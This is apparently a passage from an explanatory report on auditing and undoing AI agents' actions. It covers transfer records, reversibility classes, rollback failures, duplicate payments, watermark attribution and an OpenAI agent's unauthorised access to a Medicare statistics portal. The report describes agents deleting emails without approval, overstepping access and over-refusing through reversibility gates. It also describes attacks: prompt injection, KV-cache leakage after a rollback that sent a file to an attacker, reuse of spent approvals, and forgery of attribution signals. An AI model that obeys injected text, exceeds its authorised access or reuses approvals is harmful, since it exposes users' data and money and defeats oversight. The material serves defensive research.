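| Action record | The prompt at 10:15 contained the summary but not the original message | Whether the agent would otherwise have obeyed |

The compaction and action records together show that the harness had removed the instruction 35 minutes before the email. An auditor with only the transcript would probably conclude, wrongly, that the model had disobeyed, because the transcript contains a clear instruction followed by a clear violation.

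The same records could have prevented the email. If the harness had listed the constraint at 9:00 and checked the summary against the list at 9:40, a fixed rule could have blocked the summary or put the missing constraint back.

### The test on 240 runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a prototype that records all eight transfers and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were normal. The other 120 contained inserted faults, with 20 runs for each of six kinds:

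- an injected instruction with a false claim about its source
- a constraint dropped during compaction
- a memory stripped of its source limits
- an approval reused after a rollback
- an incomplete rollback
- a sub-agent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted data

They compared the prototype with a log of tool calls and with a trace in the format of OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software.

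| Record | Faulty runs detected | Normal runs wrongly flagged | Faulty step located |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The OpenTelemetry trace produced false alarms about legitimate privileged actions because it held no lasting record of approvals. Without model-based checks, the prototype missed only constraints that were lost in paraphrasing.

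Shah and Kathrotia also removed parts of the records to see which mattered for locating faulty steps. The share located fell from 98.3% to 48.3% without the identifiers that link passages to their sources, to 65.0% without the approval and rollback information, and to 83.3% without the lists of what each rewrite dropped.

The overhead was small. Seven of the eight kinds of record took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds to write, and the eighth, compaction records, took 81.6. The average record was 524 bytes. These times exclude the model-based checks, which are much slower. Shah and Kathrotia have not measured how much overhead those checks add or how many real losses they catch.

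The 98.3% is not comparable with DeFA's 53%, because DeFA had to infer how the steps were connected from ordinary logs of natural failures, while the prototype had records designed to expose the kinds of fault its developers inserted. The test's design also partly determined the lower scores of the other two logs, since a log of tool calls does not record summaries. The test does show that the proposed fields are sufficient to locate these faults and that ordinary traces are not.

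Tests with inserted faults leave several questions open. The runs were controlled, so it is unclear how well the records would work with live agents, some of whose actions may bypass the harness. Real failures can also combine several faults, as when an injected instruction fills the prompt, triggers a bad summary and ends up in memory. Shah and Kathrotia say that no single benchmark yet covers such chains. Most importantly, the researchers knew which fault mattered because they had inserted it. An auditor of a real run may find that a dropped constraint, three untrusted web pages and an old memory all preceded the same email, without knowing which of them caused the agent to send it.

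### Would the agent have sent the email anyway?

A transfer record can show whether a passage was in the prompt, but not whether its presence or absence affected what the agent did. To test that, an auditor could restore the prompt from just before the agent sent the email, add the missing instruction, and run the agent again with a mail tool that sends nothing. Because a model may respond differently each time, the auditor would need many runs with the instruction and many without it.

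Wang and colleagues did something similar in their inbox experiment. They kept the summaries and mailboxes the same but restated the constraint in the user's next message. Sessions with unapproved deletions fell from 30 in 100 to 13, so restating the constraint prevented a little over half of the violations. In the remaining 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the instruction had just been repeated.

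This kind of evidence gives a probability for a single email. If an auditor's reruns produced the same rates, and the instruction never made an email more likely, there would be about a 57% chance (17/30) that the agent would have obeyed the instruction had it seen it. The company would have good reason to fix its summaries, but it could not rule out that the model would have sent the email anyway.

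## Can the action be undone?

Finding out why an agent deleted a file or sent an email doesn't reverse what it did. The remedies are restoration, which returns things exactly to their earlier state, and compensation, such as a refund. An action is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state and nobody can compensate for the action at a reasonable cost.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for exact restoration:

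1. A complete copy of the earlier state exists, either in a version history or because somebody saved it before the action.
2. The principal can write that copy back without anyone else's help.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

| | Deleted file | Sent email | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a copy of the earlier state exist? | Yes, if a backup predates the deletion | Perhaps for the mailboxes, but not for what the recipient knew | Yes, the banks have the earlier balances |
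| Can the principal write it back? | Yes, if they control the backup | Not in the recipient's mailbox | No, the payee or a bank has to return the money |
| Has anyone outside seen the change or acted on it? | Perhaps, if customers relied on the file | Usually | Usually, since the payee has the money |
| Best remedy | Restoration | A correction or apology | A refund |

Even a complete copy may come too late, as it did for the rental companies that relied on PocketOS.

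Researchers disagree about how to classify emails and payments. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) lists a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction, and a settled financial transaction as irreversible. Waghmare and Sufi treat any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the stored message. The difference comes mostly from what counts as a good enough result. Zhai and colleagues require the result to be acceptable under the user's new instructions. A correction can achieve that if the email gave the wrong meeting time, but not if it revealed a customer's medical history.

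A refund may not fully undo a purchase. If an agent buys access to a cloud server and receives a key, the key may still work after a refund. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) therefore proposes treating the access as live until there is proof that the provider has destroyed it or permanently blocked its use. The agent's claim that it deleted the key does not count as proof.

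### Ways to undo an action

Few researchers have worked on undoing what agents do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviews 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions and calls rollback "the rarest capability". The existing methods suit different kinds of action.

The simplest way to undo an agent's action is to use a snapshot. The software copies the affected state before the agent acts and restores it if something goes wrong. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which system checkpoints restored local files and processes where rewinding the chat had failed. But a snapshot covers only systems that the principal controls, so it can't cancel a hotel booking.

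To undo a task with several steps, an agent can use a saga, a method that Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed for databases in 1987. Each step in the task has a compensating step. Suppose an agent arranging a business trip books a flight, reserves a hotel and then fails to get a conference ticket. The software runs the compensating steps in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. SagaLLM, a system that Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) describe in *POLAR*, generates the compensating steps when it builds the plan.

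A saga's compensating actions rarely restore the original state completely. The airline may keep a cancellation fee, and the cancellation is itself an action that can fail. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a compensable action conflicts with what the user now wants, no planning method can avoid the cost of compensating for it. This follows almost directly from their definition of "compensable", but it means that a more capable model can't reduce that cost once the agent has acted. The supplier can still reduce it by offering free cancellation.

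Some compensating steps are impossible unless the software prepares for them. After an agent deletes a database, nothing is left from which to rebuild it. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, therefore write each tool in three stages:

1. The prepare stage saves whatever a reversal would need, such as a copy of the database's structure and rows.
2. The execute stage makes the change.
3. The reverse stage is a separate script that puts the earlier state back.

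In one test, CoAgent built a library of 25 tools while working on 71 cloud maintenance tasks. All 12 tools that changed anything had a reverse script that could run, though a script that runs may still restore the wrong state. CoAgent uses these scripts to resolve conflicts between agents during a task, so it deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits its work. To reverse a wrongful deletion noticed the next morning, a manager would need a version that kept the data longer.

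Lyu and colleagues accept that some tools, such as those that send external mail or make payments, can have no reverse stage. CoAgent stages these actions, which means it prepares them but doesn't release them until every agent ahead in the queue has finished. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study in which holding external actions in a buffer for checking reduced irreversible mistakes.

Staging works only if somebody notices the mistake before release, and it doesn't suit every task. An agent repairing a live server often has to see the effect of one change before it can choose the next.

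Another approach uses a separate agent to undo actions. According to Kang and colleagues, the STRATUS system divides its work into short transactions and takes a checkpoint for each. An undo agent keeps a stack of the actions taken. If a transaction makes things worse, according to a measure of severity, the undo agent reverses that transaction's actions. This process can miss harm that the severity measure doesn't cover. For example, a measure of server health alone would not detect that a repair had exposed customer data.

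### Five classes of reversibility

To choose between these methods, the software must determine before each call whether anyone could undo it. Waghmare and Sufi defined five classes and used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools from 20 MCP servers (programs that provide tools to agents).

| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act | 333 (62.1%) |
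| R1, restorable | The call meets all three conditions for restoration | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable result at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or compensate for the effect | Never act without explicit authorization | 115 (21.5%) |

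Of the 203 tools that change something, Waghmare and Sufi labelled more than half (115) as irreversible and only 31 as fully restorable. These figures don't measure how often agents use each tool.

The class can depend on a call's arguments. For example, a database tool that can delete records might drop to R0 for a simple query that only reads them. The class can also depend on preparation. If a company promises to save a copy of a private file before each edit, the edit can count as R1 once the software confirms that it has saved the copy. Otherwise, the original class applies. A tool that nobody has classified counts as R4, unless a trusted label from its developer gives it a different class.

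MCP's labels are a poor substitute for these classes because they can't indicate that an action can be compensated for. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare the new classes with the MCP labels for 481 tools, and found disagreements for 118. For 20 tools, the agent could have acted without asking under the MCP labels but needed approval under the new classes. For another 41, the MCP labels would have required approval where the new classes did not.

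### How reliable are the labels?

Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. The ratings matched the draft labels for 75 tools, were higher for 67, and were lower for 6.

The overall match rate of 51% is hard to interpret because the sample deliberately included every tool in the two small middle classes. Weighting each class by its share of the 536 tools would raise the match rate to about 74%, mainly because the reviewer agreed with 28 of the 34 sampled R0 labels. The R1 labels are more worrying. The reviewer agreed with only one of the 31 and rated all the others as harder to undo, yet the suggested policy would let an agent use R1 tools without asking first.

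The review doesn't establish which labels are right. Sufi is one of the paper's two authors, and for 139 of the 148 ratings an AI system proposed the answer and Sufi approved it in a batch. Some of the AI's suggestions were wrong. For example, it rated a browser tool R0 because it missed an option to write the results to a file. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge all this and say that a proper test would need several people to rate the tools independently.

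Part of the disagreement comes from the definitions. If an agent edits a shared document and the software emails 12 people about the change, a reviewer could reasonably call the edit either restorable or irreversible. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, incidental notifications don't raise the class, but a reviewer who counts everyone who might have seen the change will often choose a higher class. The reviewer's assumptions about who could carry out the recovery also differed from those in the draft.

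### Asking before irreversible actions

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether the classes help decide when an agent should stop and ask. They applied several rules to 2,158 recorded runs by one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The runs came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, and τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Attacks succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

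Their rule requires confirmation before any action in classes R2 to R4. It also includes a "session guard". Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every call that could send data out as R4, unless the destination is on an approved list.

| Rule | Attack actions it would have asked about (of 29) | Approval requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
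| Ask before every action that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Classes with the session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Same, but treating web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |

The score of 29 out of 29 provides little evidence about reversibility. The classes caught the 11 extra attacks only by treating a web visit as a possible leak, since an agent can put private data in the address it requests. Without that feature, the classes caught 18 attacks, the same number as the simple rule about writing. A rule requiring confirmation before every write and every suspicious web visit might have done just as well.

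Knowing which actions were reversible barely reduced interruptions here. Both rules led to about 1.6 requests per harmless run. Letting the agent proceed whenever the software had saved a copy of a private file removed only one of the 1,904 requests, because few calls qualified.

The replay also can't show how much harm either rule would have prevented. It counts how many times the software would have prompted the user, but doesn't show whether the user would have refused or what the agent would have done next.

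### Undoing the agent's work without undoing a colleague's

The recovery tests are probably the most useful part of the study. In one, an agent edits a shared file, a colleague edits it afterwards, and somebody tries to undo the agent's edit. The researchers tried three methods of undoing it on four versions of the file, and each method gave the same result for all four.

| Method | No later edit | Colleague edited another paragraph | Colleague edited the same line |
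|---|---|---|---|
| Put back the saved copy | Restores the file | Erases the colleague's work | Erases the colleague's work |
| Put it back only if nothing has changed since | Restores the file | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |
| Three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current one | Restores the file | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's | Stops and leaves the file alone |

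The same thing happened when an agent created a database table, a colleague added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a check against only the saved state would have passed, even though the colleague's row was gone.

In git, the standard undo command removes the latest commit (a saved set of changes). If a colleague had committed after the agent, the command removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's. If the agent had committed in the middle of merging two versions of a project, the undo restored the files but lost git's record that a merge was under way. Waghmare and Sufi now say that the tool's draft label, R1, needs a condition.

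Whether closing a browser tab can be undone can depend on the browser and the type of text field, so a single label of "reversible" or "irreversible" would be wrong in some cases. In one set of tests, reopening a closed tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three browsers lost unsaved text in a rich editor, the kind with formatting buttons.

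Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in general. They also made every change in sequence, so no file was saved during a rollback, when a check that "nothing has changed" is most likely to go wrong.

That kind of timing problem is common when several agents work at once. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, agent A repairs services running a faulty version of some software while agent B sets up a test copy of one of them. B reads the service's version before A fixes it, so the test copy runs the faulty version. Both agents report success. Undoing A's repair would only make matters worse, because the mistake lies in what B read.

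CoAgent handles this by giving the agents a fixed order of priority. If agent A changes something that agent B has already read, CoAgent notifies B, and B decides whether any of its work needs correcting. If two changes arrive in the wrong order, CoAgent uses the reverse scripts to undo the later one, applies the earlier one and then reapplies the later one.

On ten pairs of tasks designed to conflict, uncoordinated agents reached a correct result in 13% of trials. CoAgent came within about 5% of the success rate of running the agents one after the other, and it finished 1.4 times as fast. The remaining failures came from agents that misjudged whether a notification mattered. The method requires every change to go through a registered tool, so an undo could still erase the work of a human colleague who edits the system directly.

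### Searching for an inverse before acting

A fixed label can't reflect the current state of a booking or an account. In Kang and colleagues' POLAR, a person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool could reverse its effects and under what conditions. Each time the agent proposes a change, POLAR searches these relations for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and checks some of the conditions against the current data.

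Each step *u* in the sequence gets a score φ(*u*) between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores *w*, the author's confidence in the relation. Compensation scores *w* × (1 − *loss*), where *loss* represents something like a cancellation fee. An irreversible step scores 0. The whole sequence scores as badly as its weakest step:

φ(sequence) = min φ(*u*), over every step *u*

Suppose an agent tries to change a seat and cancel a flight. Changing the seat back scores 0.95. Rebooking the flight has a confidence of 0.9 and a loss of 0.2, so it scores 0.9 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.72. The sequence gets the lower score, 0.72, and POLAR refuses the request because it requires at least 0.80. The refusal lists the flight as the reason, so an auditor has something specific to check.

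Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom tasks. It raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and task type. On airline tasks, it raised the scores of four of the weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points. Qwen3.5-27B had the best airline score without a gate, but with POLAR its score fell from 0.660 to 0.541 on airline tasks and from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks.

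One plausible explanation is that a weak agent's changes are often wrong, so a gate helps by blocking them, while most of the changes it blocks from a strong agent would have been correct. Kang and colleagues mention this possibility but haven't established it. If this explanation is right, gates based on reversibility will block more useful work as models improve. The scores also measure completed tasks rather than prevented harm. Kang and colleagues point out that finding a sequence of inverse steps does not prove that it would work.

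AgentRewind, which Shah and Kathrotia describe briefly, takes the opposite approach and lets the agent act, then recovers afterwards. It keeps matching checkpoints of the agent's context and its environment, and when it restores one, it gives the agent information from the earlier attempts. This avoids refusing useful work but needs an environment that the software controls. Restoring a checkpoint can't retrieve a payment from the payee, though POLAR can refuse the payment before it happens.

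### What the server keeps after a rollback

A rollback can also fail inside the system that runs the model. To save time, the server keeps a key-value (KV) cache of its calculations on text the model has already read. If the harness deletes turns from the transcript but the server keeps the cache that includes them, those turns can still influence the model.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, tested an agent that had to deliver a sensitive file. The task authorized only the finance desk to receive it. During an exploratory step, the agent read content that named an attacker's address as the recipient. The application rejected that step, removed it from the transcript and then asked the agent to deliver the file.

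The researchers ran each case with the old cache and again with a cache rebuilt from the cleaned transcript, giving the model identical new text both times. The agent sent the file to the attacker in 25 of 63 cases with the old cache and in none with the rebuilt one. The old cache had the same effect as leaving the attacker's text in the prompt, which led the agent to send the file to the attacker in the same 25 cases.

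The 63 cases combined seven open-weight models with three ways for the content to arrive and three strengths of wording. The models failed in 25 cases (40%), but two models failed in all nine of their cases and three in none, so the average doesn't describe a typical model. Text that merely stated a recipient, without giving an instruction, caused 7 of the 25 failures. LangGraph, a widely used agent framework, has a built-in feature for returning to an earlier point, but using it did not clear the cache.

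The problem affects only servers that keep a session's cache open across the rollback. Many servers reuse cached work only for text that appears in the new request, and those are safe. Zhang and Yang couldn't determine what commercial providers do behind their interfaces. Where the cache is accessible, the harness can rebuild it, cut it back to the right point or restore an earlier copy. All three methods worked in every case Zhang and Yang tried.

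An auditor could easily miss this cause, because the attacker's text appears in neither the cleaned transcript nor the final request. Shah and Kathrotia's records of state transfers would help by linking each rollback to the cache that the server used afterwards. If a provider hides its cache, they suggest recording that fact and resending the whole prompt in a way that prevents the server from reusing the cache.

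### Paying twice after a restore

Rollback can cause the opposite problem when the agent forgets something it needed to know. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, describe an agent that pays Bob $500:

1. The framework saves a checkpoint before the payment.
2. The agent creates a unique reference number and sends the payment, and the bank carries it out.
3. The agent contacts a service for a receipt. Bob controls the service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent.
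4. The framework restores the checkpoint, in which the agent has not yet paid.
5. The agent creates a new reference number and pays again.

Banks and payment companies normally use a reference number, called an idempotency key, to detect repeated requests. If an ordinary program resends a saved request, the number is the same and the bank ignores the duplicate. A language model writes the request again and may produce a different number, so the bank treats the requests as two valid payments. Even with randomness switched off, small rounding differences in the hardware can change a model's output.

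Zheng and colleagues' agent paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten trials without one. They used one model with a simulated bank, so the trials show that the failure is possible but not how common it is. They also found reports of related problems, such as tools running twice, in 12 agent frameworks. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a similar attack in LangGraph, where one approval for an invoice led to two payments.

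A restore can also bring back a used approval. In another of Zheng and colleagues' examples, a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data and the agent carries it out. An employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. If the server checks that the approval is genuine but not whether it has already been used, the second deletion succeeds. Both attempts to reuse an approval worked in the test, and both failed once the server kept a list of used approvals.

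ACRFence, a proposed remedy, sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If the call is the same apart from details such as the reference number, ACRFence returns the recorded result without running the call again. If the recipient or amount has changed, it blocks the call until somebody explicitly starts a new branch of work. It also warns the agent before the agent reuses an approval that has already been used.

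Zheng and colleagues have not tested an implementation. The comparing model could make mistakes, and an attacker could try to mislead it. Some cases are also hard to judge from the call alone. If the company owes Bob a second $500, the new payment will look like a repeat of the old one.

*Durable authorization* avoids that judgement by counting how often the agent has used each approval. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) describes CapLease, which ties every permission token to one lasting record of the user's decision. Single-use tokens alone aren't enough, because an agent that restarts can request a new one under the same approval. Across 282 workflows, checking only whether the action was authorized at the start let duplicates through, and only counting uses let unauthorized actions through. Doing both prevented both failures. A ledger kept on the server worked equally well, which suggests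 the lasting record matters more than the particular design. The company would still have to issue a separate approval for each of Bob's payments.

Neither remedy settles what to do when nobody knows whether a payment went through. Retrying may pay a bill twice, and giving up may leave it unpaid. In *Permission to Retry*, Marla and Bhatnagar (2026) tested four recovery policies on two workflow systems, with no language model involved. They tested each policy in 42 situations per system, including some where the agent's permissions changed before it could retry. Retrying with the same reference number handled 31 correctly, and checking the permission again before retrying handled 36.

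Comparing the action with a stored ledger handled all 42 cases. In six of them, the correct result was "unknown", and the software kept the action's reservation in place rather than guessing the outcome. Similarly, the recovery process in *AID-Guard* (2026) never treats a missing reply as a sign that nothing happened.

All these methods need a way to recognise when an action repeats an earlier one. Developers can attach a stable reference number to a payment tool because they know about it in advance. *Agent Mesh* (2026) argues that this approach fails when an agent invents its operations during a run, for example by writing a script that calls a supplier's website. In its tests, the duplicates occurred among operations that nobody had listed beforehand.

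### What the record must hold for an undo

A hash may be enough to prove which file an agent deleted, but undoing the deletion requires the content itself. Waghmare and Sufi want each claim that an action is reversible to cover what the action affects, what the software has saved, who may restore it, how, and under what conditions. Shah and Kathrotia list what a harness should record when it rolls an agent back. The table combines both lists and adds the state just after the action, which a guarded undo needs for comparison.

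| What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The earlier content, or the location of a saved copy and its expiry date | Nothing is left to restore |
| Who can restore it, and how | The principal finds out too late that only a supplier can do it |
| The state just after the agent's action | The undo erases a colleague's later work |
| Every completed outside effect, with the reference number used | A restored agent pays again |
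| How often the agent has used each approval | A rollback revives a spent approval |
| The matching snapshots of files, transcript, memory and server cache | Part of the system keeps the rejected work |

The harness has to keep this record where a rollback won't change it. If rolling back the agent also rolled back the record, the agent would lose the evidence of the first payment just when it needed it.

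People also need to see which effects they can still reverse. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) built an interface that marks each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it warns the user about effects it can't automatically compensate for. The 37 participants in a study felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with this interface than with a chat interface. The agent's results were the same in both conditions, so the extra trust is justified only if the labels are right. The review of Waghmare and Sufi's R1 tools gives some reason to doubt that they are.

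Saved copies create a further difficulty when a deletion is supposed to be permanent. If a customer asks a company to erase their data and an agent does so, a copy kept to reverse the deletion would defeat the request. The company would have to delete that copy too, and then it could not restore the data if the agent had erased the wrong customer's records.

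## What can be established when logs are missing or held by several parties?

Suppose a customer pastes an agent's email into a complaint form. The form keeps the text but not the identifier of the run or the name of the agent that wrote it. If the company has since lost its log, an auditor has to use whatever other records survive, such as the mail service's delivery record. Nian and colleagues expect such cases to be common, because people copy agents' output into reports and ticketing systems that strip out the technical details, and because when several companies take part in a run, each may keep only part of the trace.

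### Two limits on evidence recovery

An auditor can't recover information that nobody recorded and that left no trace elsewhere. An auditor can usually find out who received an email, because the recipient has a copy. But if a manager approved the email aloud, the auditor has only the manager's word for it.

A signature can show that a log has not changed since it was signed, but not that it was unaltered before then. Suppose an agent sends an email on Monday, a complaint arrives on Tuesday, and the company signs Monday's log on Tuesday evening. Somebody could have edited the log that afternoon, after reading the complaint.

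### A signal inside the text

Sometimes the only surviving evidence is the text that the agents produced. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose a method called implicit execution tracing (IET) for identifying which agent wrote each part of the text. It has to be in place before the agents start writing.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. IET raises some scores slightly and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on a secret key and on the preceding tokens. Each agent has its own key. The auditor needs the finished text and a registry of all the keys, and works in three steps:

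1. For each token *j* and each agent *a*, calculate a score *x*ⱼ(*a*) from that agent's key. The score tends to be positive if the agent wrote the token, and averages about zero if it did not.
2. Average the scores over a window of *w* tokens, starting at position *t*:

   f(*t*, *a*) = (1/*w*) × Σ *x*ⱼ(*a*), summed over the *w* tokens in the window

3. Find the points where the lead of the highest-scoring agent changes sharply, divide the text there, and assign each passage to the agent that scores highest in it.

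Averaging matters because a single token provides almost no information about its author. Suppose the true author's scores average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1. Over 16 tokens, the standard error of the average is 1/√16 = 0.25, which is larger than the 0.2 being measured. Over 64 tokens, it falls to 0.125. A window can also be too long, because it may then cover text by several agents. In one of the tests, accuracy was about 0.81 with a window of 16 tokens and peaked at 0.863 with 64. At 256 tokens, two runs gave 0.77 and 0.64.

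The main test used teams of four to six agents that passed messages along a chain, through a central agent or down a tree. IET assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent, compared with 19% to 32% for GPT-5-mini, which worked without any keys. Ordinary watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks normally used to show that a model wrote a text, reached 74% to 84% when each agent had its own key. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having a keyed signal, and IET's design adds a few percentage points.

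IET also recovered the order of the agents' passages, but that order doesn't establish who instructed whom. If agent B's paragraph comes after agent A's, B may have been replying to A, or a third agent may have pasted the two together.

### Why 87% and 24% measure different things

IET's accuracy was much lower in a second test, which used different data and a harder task, naming the agent responsible for a failure. The transcripts came mainly from 126 failed runs in the Who&When benchmark, and the researchers removed the agents' names from them. IET first restored the names as well as it could, and then a language model judged which agent had made the decisive mistake. This identified the right agent in 21.51% to 24.45% of cases, compared with 0% to 4.17% without IET.

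| How the model looked for the agent at fault | With IET, names present | Without IET, names removed | With IET, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole transcript at once | 54.2% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Read it step by step | 33.1% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Repeatedly chose the half with the error | 42.7% | 0% | 22.0% |

With every name present, the model was right only 33% to 54% of the time, so recovering the names perfectly would probably not have raised the results much above that. IET preserved 45% to 65% of the accuracy possible with names.

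The comparison with 0% makes IET look better than it is, because once the researchers had given every agent the same generic name, a model that read the transcript had almost no way to identify the right one. A random guess from the registry would be a fairer comparison, but the results table doesn't include one. Guessing would be right 25% of the time in a team of four, so IET's accuracy of 22% to 24% may be little better than guessing, depending on how many agents took part in each run. IET also rarely identified the step at which the run went wrong, with accuracy between 4% and 15% once the names were gone.

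An auditor could reasonably use IET to decide whose records to request first, but it would be a weak basis for blaming a particular agent and an even weaker one for blaming the company that runs it.

### Deletions and payments leave little text

IET works on generated text, and the calls that cause many side effects contain hardly any. A call that deletes a storage volume may consist of a tool's name and the volume's identifier. A payment call adds an amount and an account number. With the illustrative numbers above, a 20-token call would have a standard error of 0.22, which is too large to detect the signal. Detection would be even harder in practice because the model has little choice about these tokens. It can't change a digit of an account number to leave a mark.

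Text around the action may help identify the agent. If an agent wrote a long message explaining why it was about to delete the volume, IET might show which agent wrote the message, though a different agent could have deleted the volume. IET could also identify the agent that drafted the body of an email, but not who approved the email or where it went. A delegation token that names the agent is better evidence for deletions and payments.

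The method also requires whoever runs the model to add the signal during generation. A company that rents a model over the internet often cannot change the token scores itself. Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that every agent takes part honestly and that the auditor can be trusted with the registry.

### When somebody wants the signal gone

Ordinary changes to the text lowered accuracy only modestly. Replacing names and email addresses with placeholders barely changed the results. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by between five and six percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of the passages with unmarked text. These rewriting tests were somewhat easy, because the researchers gave the software the start and end of each agent's passage.

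No one tried to defeat the method in any of the tests. Nian, Cao and colleagues exclude deliberate removal and forgery of the signal from their claims, and *Auditable Agents* lists robustness to an attacker as an open problem. Removal would leave the auditor without an answer, while forgery could lead the auditor to confidently blame an innocent agent. An auditor should therefore never treat a missing signal as evidence that an agent did not write something, and should look for other evidence before relying on a signal that is present.

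Researchers also don't know how much any method of this kind could recover in principle. If an attacker could change the text so that it would have looked the same whichever agent wrote it, no analysis of the text could identify the author. Researchers have yet to establish how close an attacker could get to this without changing the meaning, and how much text an auditor would then need.

### Reaching a verdict from three partial records

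More often, the evidence exists but no single party holds all of it. The table shows a typical division.

| Party | What it usually holds | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator of the agent | The task, the approvals and the harness's log | Proof of what the outside service did |
| Model provider | The text going into and out of the model, linked to a customer account | Whether the harness ran the tool call |
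| Receiving service | The request that arrived and its effect | The user's instructions and any approval |

Suppose a rule requires a manager to approve each refund over $500 before the agent pays it. The operator's record shows that a manager approved refund 88 at 10:02. The bank's record shows a $700 payment with reference 88 at 10:01. If the operator didn't log the time of the payment, neither party can tell from its own record whether the refund broke the rule. Together, the records show that the bank paid before the manager approved the refund, as long as the two clocks agree to within a minute.

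The joint verdict is also only as reliable as the least reliable record it depends on. If the bank signs its entries but the operator keeps approvals in a database that the operator's staff can edit, the bank's signature does not protect the approval time from being changed.

Kühlewind and Birkholz describe two safeguards for records that several parties keep separately, which companies could use alone or together. Attestation adds a signed statement certifying a record's content or the software that produced it. A transparency log is an append-only register, kept by a separate service, that issues a receipt for each record, making it hard to deny later that the record existed. As a cheaper alternative to an outside store, each agent could send copies of its records to the agent it is dealing with, over their existing connection. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that this places more trust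 in the agents' operators. Still, to hide a later change to its own copy, an operator would have to persuade the other operator to make the same change.

The bank can't share its customers' transactions, and the operator may not want to reveal its prompts. Two cryptographic techniques could help in principle. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement about data without showing the data. For example, the operator might prove that every refund over $500 in a log with a given hash has an approval attached. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data while keeping their inputs private. If the operator's list had 40 refunds and the bank's had 41, they could learn that one had no match without exchanging the lists.

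Like signatures, these two techniques can't reveal a refund that is missing from the data they cover, so only the comparison with the bank's list would reveal the omission. They could help an independent record expose less private information, but they couldn't replace that record.

There is little evidence that any of this works for agents. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe an architecture, and Brömme says that the proposal for blockchain-anchored records includes no evaluation of performance or security. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the overhead of their checkpoints, but keeping one log verifiable is easier than combining several logs to reach a verdict.

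*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) addresses a narrower question that the receiving service often faces, which is whose agent it was. Under its proposal, the service plants a distinctive signal, called a canary, in the content it shows the agent. The service then sends the canary and a narrow time window to the model provider, which searches its logs for the canary and finds the account behind the agent, a link that neither party could make alone. This could work even for an agent that writes almost nothing, but the service has to plant the canary while the agent is still active. An exact phrase may also be lost if the agent summarises the page, so the paper also proposes canaries based on meaning, which a classifier looks for in the provider's logs.

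### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament that November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Its task was to research medical spending. It reached the portal early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States) and retrieved both public and non-public data.

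OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency noticed it until the following afternoon.

According to the email, the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file, but OpenAI had found no evidence that it had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The strength of that finding depends on which records OpenAI searched. A complete transcript of the run would be good evidence of what the agent requested and received, but weaker evidence of what else happened on the server as a result.

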